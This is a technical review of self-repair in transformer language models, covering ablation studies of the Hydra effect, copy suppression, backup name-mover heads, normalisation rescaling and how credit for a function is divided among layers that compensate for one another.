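"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compared every sublayer's direct effect before and after an ablation. When the attention sublayer of layer 18 was ablated, for example, the attention sublayer of layer 20 contributed much more to the top token than in the intact run. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Other attention sublayers hardly changed. Many later MLPs had been lowering the top token's logit, and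 after the ablation they lowered it less. The ablation replaced the sublayer's output with other outputs, whose effects varied a lot, and only their average reliably reduced the sublayer's direct effect to about zero.

They repeated this for every layer and prompt. For each ablation, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later sublayers and called the total the compensatory effect, which would be 1.2 in the three-layer example. For each attention sublayer, they fitted a straight line across the prompts, relating the compensatory effect to the sublayer's direct effect in the intact run.

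Such a fit gives two numbers that are easy to confuse. The slope measures how much of the loss later sublayers make up for. A slope of 0.7 means that they restore about 0.7 for every 1.0 of contribution lost. The share of variance explained measures how closely the prompts follow the line. If later sublayers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the fit would explain 100% of the variance, even though very little was repaired.

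The size of the lost contribution explained up to 92% of the variance in the response, with the peak at layer 23. In the middle layers, where the responses were strongest, later sublayers restored about 70% of the lost logit on average. The slope was below one at every layer past 13, so ablations still reduced the logit, but by much less than the direct effects alone would predict.

The relationship was weak in the first and last layers. Early sublayers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, as we would expect if they mainly prepare information for later layers. The last few sublayers have few layers after them that could respond. The source of the response also shifted with depth, from mostly attention sublayers to mostly MLPs. At layer 23, nearly all of it came from MLPs lowering the top token's logit less than they did before the ablation.

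These results are good evidence that compensation is substantial when this model recalls a fact. But replacing a whole attention sublayer removes the output of all its heads at once, which is a larger disturbance than in most studies of single components. Short factual prompts are also a narrow sample of the text a model processes.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda addressed both limitations by ablating one head at a time on text from The Pile, the Pythia models' training data. In their main experiment, they ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens. For each head, they measured its direct effect on the correct next token's logit and how much that logit changed when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text. They subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary from every logit, because adding the same amount to all logits doesn't change the probabilities.

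Averaged over all the text, many heads showed partial repair. Ablating them lowered the correct token's logit by less than they had contributed to it. This was true even of some heads in the last layer. Pythia runs its attention and MLP sublayers in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after these heads, and the apparent repair must come from there.

Most heads contribute strongly on only a few tokens, so an average over all text mostly reflects tokens where a head contributes little. The researchers therefore also looked only at the 2% of tokens on which a head's direct effect was highest, about 20,000 of the million. On these tokens too, they found repair after ablating many heads in the later layers of several models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B, though they used smaller samples of text for some models. The repair was usually incomplete, leaving a small but noticeable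 drop in the logit.

The amount of repair differed greatly between heads, which Rushing and Nanda say rules out a simple rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired". The 70% that McGrath and colleagues reported is an average for whole sublayers on factual prompts, so it is consistent with this variation but can't be applied to a particular head. Rushing and Nanda also mention, without giving measurements, that some familiar kinds of head, such as induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token, do not seem to be repaired at all.

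Repair varied as much from token to token for single heads as for whole layers, though the researchers had thought single heads might give cleaner results. For Pythia-410M, they plotted four hand-picked heads on 5,000 individual tokens each. Two showed repair on average, but on many tokens the repair was close to zero or far larger than the contribution lost by ablating the head. When repair exceeds that lost contribution, the model gives the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. For the other two heads, there was no clear relationship between how much the head contributed and how much ablating it lowered the correct token's logit. One of these contributed strongly on some tokens, which led the researchers to suggest that later components may repair some heads almost completely.

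This unevenness makes it hard to give one figure for how much a model repairs. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 on one token, of which later components repair 0.5, and 0.01 on another, where the logit happens to be 0.1 above the predicted value. The repaired shares are 50% and 1,000%, which average 525%. Dividing total repair by total contribution instead gives 0.6 out of 1.01, or 59%. When Rushing and Nanda estimated how much of a head's direct effect normalisation makes up for, they set shares below 0 to 0 and shares above 100% to 100%. Even then, an average of 30% could mean 30% repair on every token, or full repair on three tokens in ten and none on the rest.

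Some of the variation may come from the ablation itself. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually changed the values of single neurons while models judged statements true or false. They paired each true statement with a matching false one and moved a neuron from its value on one towards its value on the other. Within this range, the contributions of most of the later components they examined changed roughly in proportion to the change in the neuron's value.

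Ordinary ablations do not control that distance. If a neuron's value is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero moves it twice as far as swapping in the false statement's value. If the values are 4 and 3.5, it moves eight times as far. The same method can therefore be a mild change on one prompt and an extreme one on another, and later components will respond differently. This could explain part of the noise in Rushing and Nanda's results, but the experiments do not show how much, because they covered one narrow task with matched pairs of statements, which ordinary text lacks.

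### What the measure leaves out

The self-repair formula compares the change in a logit with a direct effect on that logit. Many components act indirectly, by writing information that later components use, and the formula can completely miss repair of these indirect effects. Suppose head A has no direct effect but writes information that head B uses to select which name to copy, and B adds 1.0 to the correct name's logit. If we ablate A and head C supplies the same information, B still adds 1.0. The logit and the direct effect are both unchanged, so the formula gives zero even though C has fully replaced A. If nothing replaces A, the formula gives −1.0, which is breakage.

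Rushing and Nanda describe their focus on direct effects as a strong limitation of their work. McGrath and colleagues raise the similar question of whether later layers also replace the information that an ablated sublayer would have supplied to other sublayers. They suggest that ablating several components at once could help answer this.

A small self-repair value can mean that later components barely responded to the ablation, or that their large responses cancelled out. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly. Ablating it lowers the contribution of a second head, which depends on its output, by 0.3 and raises that of a third head by 0.4. The logit falls by 0.4, so the self-repair is 0.1, even though the third head made up for 0.4.

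In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that copy the right name in the Mary-and-John task and measured how the other heads responded. In Pythia-12B, the changes in the other heads' direct effects added up to only 0.07 logits, excluding two heads that work against the right name. But when the researchers forced the heads that had responded most helpfully to keep their usual output at the answer position, the model lost about 0.30 logits more. This suggests that those heads' responses had supported the prediction far more than the 0.07-logit total indicates. The researchers propose that opposing changes in other heads may have hidden this support, but they have not tested that explanation.

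A single logit can also misrepresent the prediction as a whole. Suppose ablating a head that contributes to "trumpet" leaves its logit at 3.0 but raises "piano" from 1.0 to 3.0. This counts as full repair under the formula, but if the only other token, "guitar", stays at 0, the probability of "trumpet" falls from 0.84 to 0.49. Subtracting the average logit would hardly help in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, because one competing token barely changes the average. Scoring one name against another, as in the Mary-and-John task, does detect a rise in the competing name, but not in other tokens.

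### Larger models and newer measurements

Published measurements for models released in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The two 2026 studies above both used models from 2024 or earlier. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues compared six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between them are less likely to come from the training data.

Removing a fixed number of heads would do different amounts of damage in different models. The researchers therefore removed the output of the strongest name-copying heads, scaling down the last one where necessary, until the lost direct contribution was about 0.8 logits. They chose the heads on one set of prompts and measured the results on 2,000 new ones. The share repaired is the lost contribution minus the loss at the output, divided by the lost contribution:

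| Pythia model | Direct contribution lost (logits) | Loss at the output (logits) | Share repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

On average, the three smallest models did slightly better without the heads, so their repair exceeded the loss. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, more than half of the loss reached the output. In a separate comparison at a loss of 0.5 logits, the smallest model also repaired more than the largest, about 0.55 logits against 0.12.

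Compensation can still be large in absolute terms in a model of intermediate size. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Based on the direct effects, ablating many more heads should have made the model prefer the wrong name on average, but it still preferred the right one.

The team also damaged heads without removing them, by rounding their weights to 4-bit precision. With a deliberately crude form of rounding, ten heads in Pythia-410M lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, while the output lost only 0.54. Later components therefore also respond to heads that still work, but badly. With more careful rounding, the share of the lost direct contribution that reached the output was 55% in the smallest Pythia model and 91% in the largest, though it did not rise steadily with model size.

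The trend with size rests mainly on one family of models, each trained once, and on one kind of sentence. A second family, OPT, showed a similar trend under rounding. But size alone does not determine how much a model repairs. The Chinchilla-type model with 7 billion parameters restored about 70% of the loss in its middle layers, more than twice the share that Pythia-6.9B restored. The two experiments differed in almost everything else. The Chinchilla experiment replaced the outputs of whole attention sublayers with their outputs on other prompts during factual recall, while the Pythia experiment set selected heads to zero in a name-copying task. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the models themselves would require the same ablation on the same task in both.

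## What causes the compensation

Compensation comes partly from the final normalisation, which rescales the output, and partly from later components. Rushing and Nanda had expected later attention heads and MLPs to do nearly all of the repair. But when they ablated a head and froze every later component at its intact output, so that only the final normalisation could change, the correct token's logit still recovered a noticeable part of its loss. Of the later components that contribute, some had been counteracting the ablated component, while others start to perform a similar function.

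### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Call the final normalisation's divisor $S$ in the intact run and $S'$ after the ablation. The simplest case is a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, where only this normalisation can respond. Let $r$ be the final stream, $u$ the token's unembedding vector (with the learned constants folded in), and $\Delta H$ the change in the head's output. The new logit is

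$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r + \Delta H)\cdot u}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{r\cdot u}{S} + \frac{\Delta H\cdot u}{S}\right) = \frac{S}{S'}\big(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\big)$$

Subtracting the original logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, the ablation removes all of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, a self-repair of 0.19.

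In this case the repair equals $(S/S' - 1)(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE})$, which is 2% of the 9.5 logits that remain. For a given ratio, the repair depends mostly on the other components' contributions and hardly at all on the ablated head's. If the head's direct effect were only 0.1, the same ratio would restore 0.198, and the logit would be about 0.1 higher than before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda observed this in Pythia-160M, where zero-ablating a last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had been contributing to it.

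The divisor applies to every logit, so the rescaling also widens the gaps between tokens' logits. With a ratio of 1.02, a gap of 10 grows by 0.2. This makes the model more confident in whatever it predicts without the head. If removing the head has put "piano" ahead of "trumpet", the rescaling increases that lead and does not restore the head's effect.

The ratio exceeds 1 whenever an ablation shortens the stream. If a stream of length 10 includes a head's vector of length 1 that points the same way as the rest of the stream, removing that vector leaves a length of 9 and a ratio of 1.11. If the vector is at right angles to the rest, the length falls only to 9.95, and the ratio is 1.005. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, especially on tokens where the head contributes strongly, because other components are probably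 predicting the same token. A replacement output from unrelated text rarely points that way, so it doesn't restore the lost length. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most strongly, the ratio exceeded 1 in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

On the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, normalisation made up for about 30% of the head's direct effect on average, across many layers of several models. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate, because it depends on the cap they placed on each token's share. They sometimes describe the figure as a share of the *repair*, which is a different quantity. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 logits and the model restores 0.3, of which 0.15 comes from normalisation, then normalisation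 makes up for 30% of the direct effect but provides half of the repair.

Normalisation played a smaller role in other experiments. When Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues ablated ten name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL, it supplied about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits of repair. It never supplied more than 0.21, and once they had ablated more than about 140 heads, it slightly added to the damage. They measured the logit gap between two names, which was only about 4.6 in the intact model, so there was less to amplify than in the example above. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation in the cases they checked. They moved a neuron to its value on a matching statement, which need not shorten the residual stream.

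### Erasure that stops when its target is gone

Late MLPs often lower the logit of the top token, and McGrath and colleagues found that they lower it less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this effect anti-erasure and explain how it produces repair. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one responds by adding $-0.7x$. If $x$ is 1.0, the two together add 0.3. Zero-ablating the early component sets both contributions to zero, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula then gives 0.7 logits of repair, although no other component has taken over the early component's function.

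The compensation requires the earlier component to affect the later one. If a third component had triggered both, the later one would still subtract 0.7 after the earlier one was ablated, and the logit would fall by the full 1.0.

McGrath and colleagues contrast erasure with replacement in a toy model whose output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals some input $u$. A perfect eraser sets $f = -x$, so $y$ is always 0. A perfect replacement adds nothing while $x$ is intact and adds $u$ when an ablation sets $x$ to 0, so $y$ is always $u$. Ablating $x$ has zero total effect in both cases. The two can be told apart in the intact run, where $f$ is $-u$ for the eraser and 0 for the replacement.

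To find out which parts of an MLP do the erasing, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the final MLP of Pythia-160M. On each token, they looked at the neuron whose change did the most to restore the correct token's logit. On many tokens, this neuron lowered the logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the MLP as a whole usually raised it. In Llama-7B, where each MLP has 11,008 neurons, the most helpful neuron in the last MLP alone made up for at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens where that effect was largest.

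The helpful neurons vary between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons erase different kinds of tokens, as the suppression neurons in late layers do.

Choosing the most helpful neuron separately for each token makes the repair look more concentrated than it is, since one of several thousand small changes will always be the largest. The researchers found that about 40% of the neurons in the final MLP changed slightly and that these changes largely cancelled out, so the top few neurons can add up to more than the whole layer's repair. In Llama-7B, only the most helpful neuron was typically an eraser.

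### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also erase predictions made by earlier components. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that lower the correct name's logit in the Mary-and-John task. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", a word already in the text. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

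To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers deleted everything else from the head's output. On ordinary web text, they used KL divergence to compare the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from ablating the head's entire direct effect. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the output.

This behaviour leads naturally to repair. If we ablate the name movers, which predict the right name, the head has much less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and added up the resulting changes in the direct effects of later heads. The two heads that work against the right name accounted for 39% of the total. Backup heads also contributed, but they respond in a different way:

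| Later head | When name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to that name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy-suppressing | attends to it more | lowers its logit |
| Backup | attends to it less | raises its logit |

Ablating the name movers reverses both changes in attention, and both reversals raise the correct name's logit. One copy suppression head can also compensate for the loss of another. The head in layer 11 suppresses a token less when the head in layer 10 has already suppressed it, so ablating the layer 10 head increases suppression by the layer 11 head.

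It is less clear what these heads respond to. When the researchers removed the direction predicting the right name from the name movers' output, most backup heads behaved almost the same, so they must respond to some other part of that output. Even the layer-10 head's attention was influenced slightly more by this other part than by the predicted name, so suppressing a prediction is only part of the explanation.

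A head that subtracts 0.4 logits in the intact run can restore about 0.4 by stopping, so the original suppression sets a rough limit on this kind of repair. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues measured 0.41 logits of suppression, and ablating the ten strongest name-copying heads removed 0.32 of it. Other heads and MLPs added 0.51 logits of repair.

The limit also helps explain why larger Pythia models repair less. The last two columns come from experiments that removed about 0.5 and 0.8 logits of direct contribution respectively:

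| Pythia model | Suppression in the intact run | Loss remaining after its release | Share of the remainder offset by other heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410M | 1.1 logits | 27% | about 80% |
| 12B | 0.2 logits | almost 90% | about 9% |

The large model has less suppression to release, and its other heads also make up for less of what remains.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues suggest that smaller models need suppression because they overshoot. In the four smaller Pythia models, the logit lens shows the gap between the right and wrong names rising above its final value and then falling. In the two largest, the gap peaks at the output. During training, the size of the overshoot and the strength of suppression broadly rose and fell together. But these measurements are not independent, because late heads that suppress the right name also pull the final gap below its earlier peak. Stronger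 suppression therefore produces a larger overshoot by itself. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern doesn't establish why suppression develops. Removing the suppressing heads' contributions and checking whether the gap still fell would help separate the two explanations.

### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Ahmad and colleagues argue that repair in general is the release of an influence that was already there. In each of the four models in their true-or-false experiment, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. On their scale $\lambda$, 1 is a core neuron's value on the statement itself, −1 its value on the matching opposite statement, and 0 the point halfway between. They fitted a straight line to each later component's contribution to the verdict:

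$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the component responds to the core neurons. A component with a negative slope, called a counterweight, contributes more as the core signal weakens.

This one rule can look like two different mechanisms. With a slope of −2, a component whose $\text{own}_r$ is 0 contributes −2 in the intact run and 0 at the midpoint, like an eraser that has stopped. With the same slope, a component whose $\text{own}_r$ is 2 contributes 0 in the intact run and 2 at the midpoint, like an idle backup that has switched on. An ordinary ablation compares only two points, so it can't distinguish a steady response from a switch with a threshold.

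Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, such as single neurons and parts of heads, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 negative and 16 positive). Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted contributions at two others with a median error of about 9% of the component's range. In the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten GPT-2 small heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

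This is evidence against the idea that some components switch on only when something breaks, at least in these tasks. But many smooth responses look nearly straight over a limited range, and these responses levelled off beyond $\lambda = -1$, where the lines no longer fit. The high share of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers selected components whose output vectors strongly favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity. A negative slope also doesn't explain why a component responds that way.

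### Later heads that take over a task

Backup heads that do little in the intact model have little suppression to reduce. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish these dormant backups from components irrelevant to the task. Its method therefore removes the main components first, then ranks the others by how much more harm their ablation does than it did in the intact model. On the Mary-and-John task, the method recovered the known backup heads and confirmed that they cause some of the repair. The paper also reports tests on eight models from six families other than GPT-2.

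Iterative inference offers a reason why later heads might be able to take over. If every layer reduces the error in a running guess, a larger error leaves more for later layers to correct. Suppose that each of three layers closes half the remaining gap to a target logit of 4:

| | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| First layer ablated | – | 2 | 1 | 3.0 |
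| Second layer ablated | 2 | – | 1 | 3.0 |
| Third layer ablated | 2 | 1 | – | 3.0 |

The layers' direct effects on the logit are 2, 1 and 0.5, but ablating any one layer lowers the logit by 0.5. The layers compensate for one another without any special backup mechanism.

Rushing and Nanda propose a version of this for attention heads. An early component writes a signal that a task, such as copying a name, needs doing. The first head that can do the task reads the signal, does the task and writes that it is complete. If we ablate this head, the original signal remains, and a later head that can do the same task responds to it.

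To look for signs of such a completion signal, they added a head's output back into the stream that head reads. In heads they call self-repressing, the direct effect then fell, and for one such head in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium it fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. This fits a head whose output signals that its task is complete, and which does less when that signal is already in the stream. But in other heads, which were self-reinforcing, the direct effect rose, and some heads showed a mixture of both. Adding a vector can also increase the length of the stream vector, so that normalisation shrinks everything else the head reads. This alone might weaken some heads, and adding an unrelated vector of the same length would be a useful control.

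The name-copying heads provide better evidence. When Rushing and Nanda fed the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names, so the two sets of heads evidently respond to something in common. McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads attend less to names that the name movers have already copied, which also fits the proposal.

Iterative inference is a weaker explanation for induction heads and previous-token heads, which apparently go unrepaired. Rushing and Nanda suggest that their tasks may be so basic that dedicated heads always handle them. However, the self-repair formula could miss repair of previous-token heads, because they mainly supply information to later heads. Induction heads are the more serious counterexample, because they often affect the logits directly. Models also contain circuits in which heads at different depths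 do different jobs and later heads use the results of earlier ones. A later head cannot easily redo an early step if the heads that need its result have already run. Iterative inference therefore seems a plausible account of tasks that several heads can do, such as copying a name, but not of everything the layers do.

### Corrections between adjacent layers

Layers also counteract one another when nothing has been removed. Patrawala and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the contributions of every pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens, whereas Csordás and colleagues compared each contribution with the whole stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the stack. The contributions of layers farther apart were at right angles or pointed in similar directions. If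 the contributions of two neighbouring layers are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first along the first's direction.

Training produces this pattern. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining, had begun to appear by 21%, and then strengthened and spread to more layers. The MLPs seem to carry out most of the correction, since each MLP's output tends to oppose the outputs of the previous MLP and the attention sublayer just before it. The outputs of attention sublayers tend to agree with each other.

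To test whether a layer responds to the layer before it, the researchers multiplied one layer's contribution by a factor between 0 and 2 before passing the residual stream on. As the factor increased, the next layer opposed the original contribution more strongly, and the relationship was almost linear. With a factor of 0, the similarity between the next layer's output and the original contribution became positive in some layers, especially early ones, so the next layer wrote part of what was missing.

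This resembles self-repair, but the positive similarity may instead show that neighbouring layers can do overlapping work, without any mechanism for detecting a loss. A factor of 0 gives the second layer exactly the stream that the first one received. Lad and colleagues found that MLPs in the first half of the stack, when moved one place earlier, produce output similar to that of the layer they replace.

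Patrawala and colleagues also used the Jacobian, here a table of how a small change in the next layer's input changes its contribution. From a symmetrised version, they calculated an eigenvalue for each direction in the stream, which gives the layer's response to one extra unit along that direction:

| Eigenvalue | Layer's response to 1 extra unit | What remains in the stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
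| −1 | removes 1 | 0 |
| 0 | none | 1 |
| 0.5 | adds 0.5 | 1.5 |

One analysis covered the 50 directions that made up the largest part of the previous layer's contribution. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and, less strongly, near 0.5 where neighbouring layers opposed each other, and near 0 where they did not. When the layers oppose each other, the second therefore seems to cancel some directions completely and strengthen others, instead of shrinking everything equally. These 50 directions account for only slightly more than 15% of the contribution's variance, so the analysis leaves out most of what the previous layer wrote.

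In the researchers' interpretation, which they call "propose-and-reject", one layer writes several candidates and the next uses more context to remove the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". Corrections are more common on numbers and punctuation than on many ordinary words, and they become more frequent later in long texts, which is consistent with a role for context. However, the researchers did not test this interpretation, and the example is hypothetical.

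Normalisation is unlikely to be the whole cause of the compensation. It would provide a simpler explanation, in which layers write too much because normalisation removes the residual stream's length from their input, and the next layer trims the excess. However, the pattern also appears in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which place their normalisation differently, and uniform trimming would not explain why some directions are cancelled and others strengthened.

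The corrections cannot be the general cause of self-repair either. GPT-2 shows self-repair but lacks the pattern between adjacent layers, which the Phi models also lack. In the Chinchilla-type model, part of the repair came from beyond the next layer, as the attention sublayer of layer 20 responded to an ablation in layer 18. The pattern may still contribute to repair in models that have it, but this would need a direct test.

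### Why training would produce repair

It is puzzling that training produces self-repair, which protects a model from damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues point out that self-repair looks like a waste of parameters.

The researchers who discovered backup heads in GPT-2 small suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training, which discourages dependence on any single component. But McGrath and colleagues found strong repair in their Chinchilla-type model, which was trained without any dropout, and the Pythia models, also trained without it, show repair too. Repair therefore does not require dropout, although dropout could still increase it. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia than in GPT-2, as expected if dropout increases repair. The two families also differ in other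 ways, so training the same model with and without dropout would be a better test.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that "natural dropout" causes repair. If updates during training occasionally break a component, a network that can tolerate the failure will have a lower loss until the component recovers. This would make repair useful during training even if it has no use afterwards. They present no evidence that such failures are common enough to matter. They also mention superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as an alternative, but they don't work out how it would produce repair.

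The remaining possibility is that repair is a by-product of mechanisms that are useful in an intact model. This is clearly true of rescaling, since normalisation is part of the architecture and divides by a smaller number whenever the residual stream has a smaller norm. It is also plausible for copy suppression, since removing the direct effect of the layer-10 head changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, so the head improves ordinary predictions by reducing excess confidence.

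McDougall and colleagues caution that a head's current use may not be the reason it formed. They discuss three possible reasons:

- to reduce overconfidence, because raising the probability of an already likely token gains little if it is right and costs a lot if it is wrong
- to restrain earlier heads that copy words too readily
- to offset a tendency to predict the current token again, which can arise when a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does

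The third explanation cannot be the whole one, because Pythia models use separate embedding and unembedding matrices and still have some copy suppression. None of the three explanations requires the model to prepare for losing a component.

Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup name movers also copy names in intact runs on more general text. These heads are inactive in the Mary-and-John sentences, where earlier heads have already copied the name, but training could have produced them for the many other sentences in which they are useful. This weakens what looks like the strongest case for repair as a purpose in itself, which is that dormant backup heads seem to activate only when another head fails.

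## Crediting a function to one layer when others compensate

If later components respond to an ablation, there is more than one correct answer to how much a layer matters. Suppose layer $A$ adds 2 to the logit of "trumpet", and a later layer $B$ adds 2 only if $A$ has not. Ignoring everything else in the model, the possible outcomes are:

| Layers running | $A$ adds | $B$ adds | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
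| $A$ and $B$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $A$ only | 2 | – | 2 |
| $B$ only | – | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | – | – | 0 |

Removing either layer alone changes nothing, while removing both costs 2. The direct effects in the intact run are 2 for $A$ and 0 for $B$. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total by averaging what each layer adds over every order in which we could switch the layers on. $A$ adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, and the same is true of $B$:

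$$\phi_A = \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 2) = 1$$

We need the direct effects to find out which layer produced the logit in this run, and the single removals to choose one layer to delete. Both layers look equally dispensable when removed one at a time, and only the joint removal shows that deleting both would be a mistake. The Shapley values split the 2 logits equally between the layers, so they don't show that $B$ wrote nothing.

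McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the ones that take over after an ablation. They suggest looking to theories of actual causality, which try to define what caused a particular outcome. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies ideas from this literature to interpretability. The case of $A$ and $B$ is an example of preemption, because $A$ produces the outcome and stops $B$ from producing it. In overdetermination, both causes act at once and either would have been enough, as when two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. Mueller expects an ordinary ablation to find the active component in a case of preemption but miss the backup. In this example it would miss $A$ as well, because $B$ makes up for the whole loss when $A$ is ablated.

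### Three reasons why a layer can seem unnecessary

Removing a whole middle layer often does little harm to a model's performance. This may be because the layer contributes little, because another layer already does the same work, or because later layers change their outputs to compensate.

Two layers can supply the same information without any layer changing its output when one of them is removed. Suppose $A$ and $B$ both write that the text is about Miles Davis, and a later layer $C$ adds 2 to the logit for "trumpet" if at least one copy is present. Removing $A$ changes neither $B$'s output nor $C$'s. If $A$ and $B$ had each added 2 directly to the logit, removing one would have lowered it by 2, so duplication hides a layer's importance only if something later in the model needs just one copy. The prediction can also stay the same when the logit falls, if that logit was far enough ahead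 of the others.

Three measurements together can separate these cases:

| Reason for tolerance | Layer's contribution in the intact run | Later contributions after removing it | Removing it with its partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small contribution | small | hardly change | costs about the sum of the two single removals |
| Duplication | substantial | hardly change | costs more than the sum |
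| Compensation | substantial | change and offset the loss | costs more than the sum |

Joint removal alone can't distinguish duplication from compensation, or a backup from a layer that erases another layer's output. If $A$ adds 2 and $B$ responds by subtracting 1.4, the logit is 0.6. Removing $A$ lowers the logit by 0.6, removing $B$ raises it by 1.4, and removing both lowers it by 0.6. The joint drop is again larger than the sum of the separate drops, which is −0.8. To tell these cases apart, we have to record what $B$ writes in the intact run. Contributions to a logit aren't enough for the first column either, since the copies that $C$ reads may not affect any logit directly.

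Another useful test removes a layer while holding later layers at the outputs they had in the intact model. Any additional damage is what the later layers' responses had been preventing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* applied this test to attention heads in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must choose between two names. Removing the three main name-copying heads lowered the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backup heads at their intact outputs lowered the lead by another 0.57 logits. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

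The available measurements for layers come from different studies. Csordás and colleagues measured the size of whole layers' contributions, and Sun and colleagues looked for duplicates by replacing middle layers with copies. McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effects of later sublayers before and after an ablation, which is the best evidence of active compensation at the scale of layers. Because the models and prompts differ, we cannot combine the results to explain why any particular layer can be removed.

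Llama-2 70B kept its MMLU score after losing a block of about 40 of its 80 layers. The deleted layers cannot have been removable only because they could compensate for one another, since all of them were gone. The remaining layers could still have duplicated their work or compensated for the loss.

Li and Janson tested joint removal in a more controlled way. For each layer of GPT-2 XL, they replaced the outputs of all later attention sublayers at the last position with constants chosen to do as little damage as possible. From around layer 35 of 48 onward, this changed the model's output by less than 0.01. The later attention sublayers therefore supplied little information that was necessary for the prediction, and because they were all replaced together, none of them can have been compensating for another. However, the later MLPs could still have changed their outputs in response.

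### What common remedies fix

Ablations can put a model into internal states that no input would produce. To limit this, Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation factor, using path patching or avoiding zero ablation.

Resample ablation usually keeps the stream closer to its normal length than zero ablation does. Li and Janson compared several replacements with a more careful one, the component's output on the same sentence with different names. Importance estimates from zero ablation had a rank correlation of 0.59 with those from the more careful replacement, while estimates from resample ablation had a correlation of 0.83. However, resampling can insert false information, and later layers can still compensate. In the two-layer example, $B$ compensates whether the replacement is an output from an unrelated prompt or a vector of zeros.

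Freezing the normalisation factor removes the part of the repair that comes from rescaling. When the *Conditional Co-Ablation* experiments added this control, the known backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their measured importance, and other heads showed less growth. The control therefore made the backups easier to identify but did not stop them from responding. Freezing the factor also creates an artificial situation, so this method can estimate a component's contribution but is not suitable for predicting the effect of deleting it.

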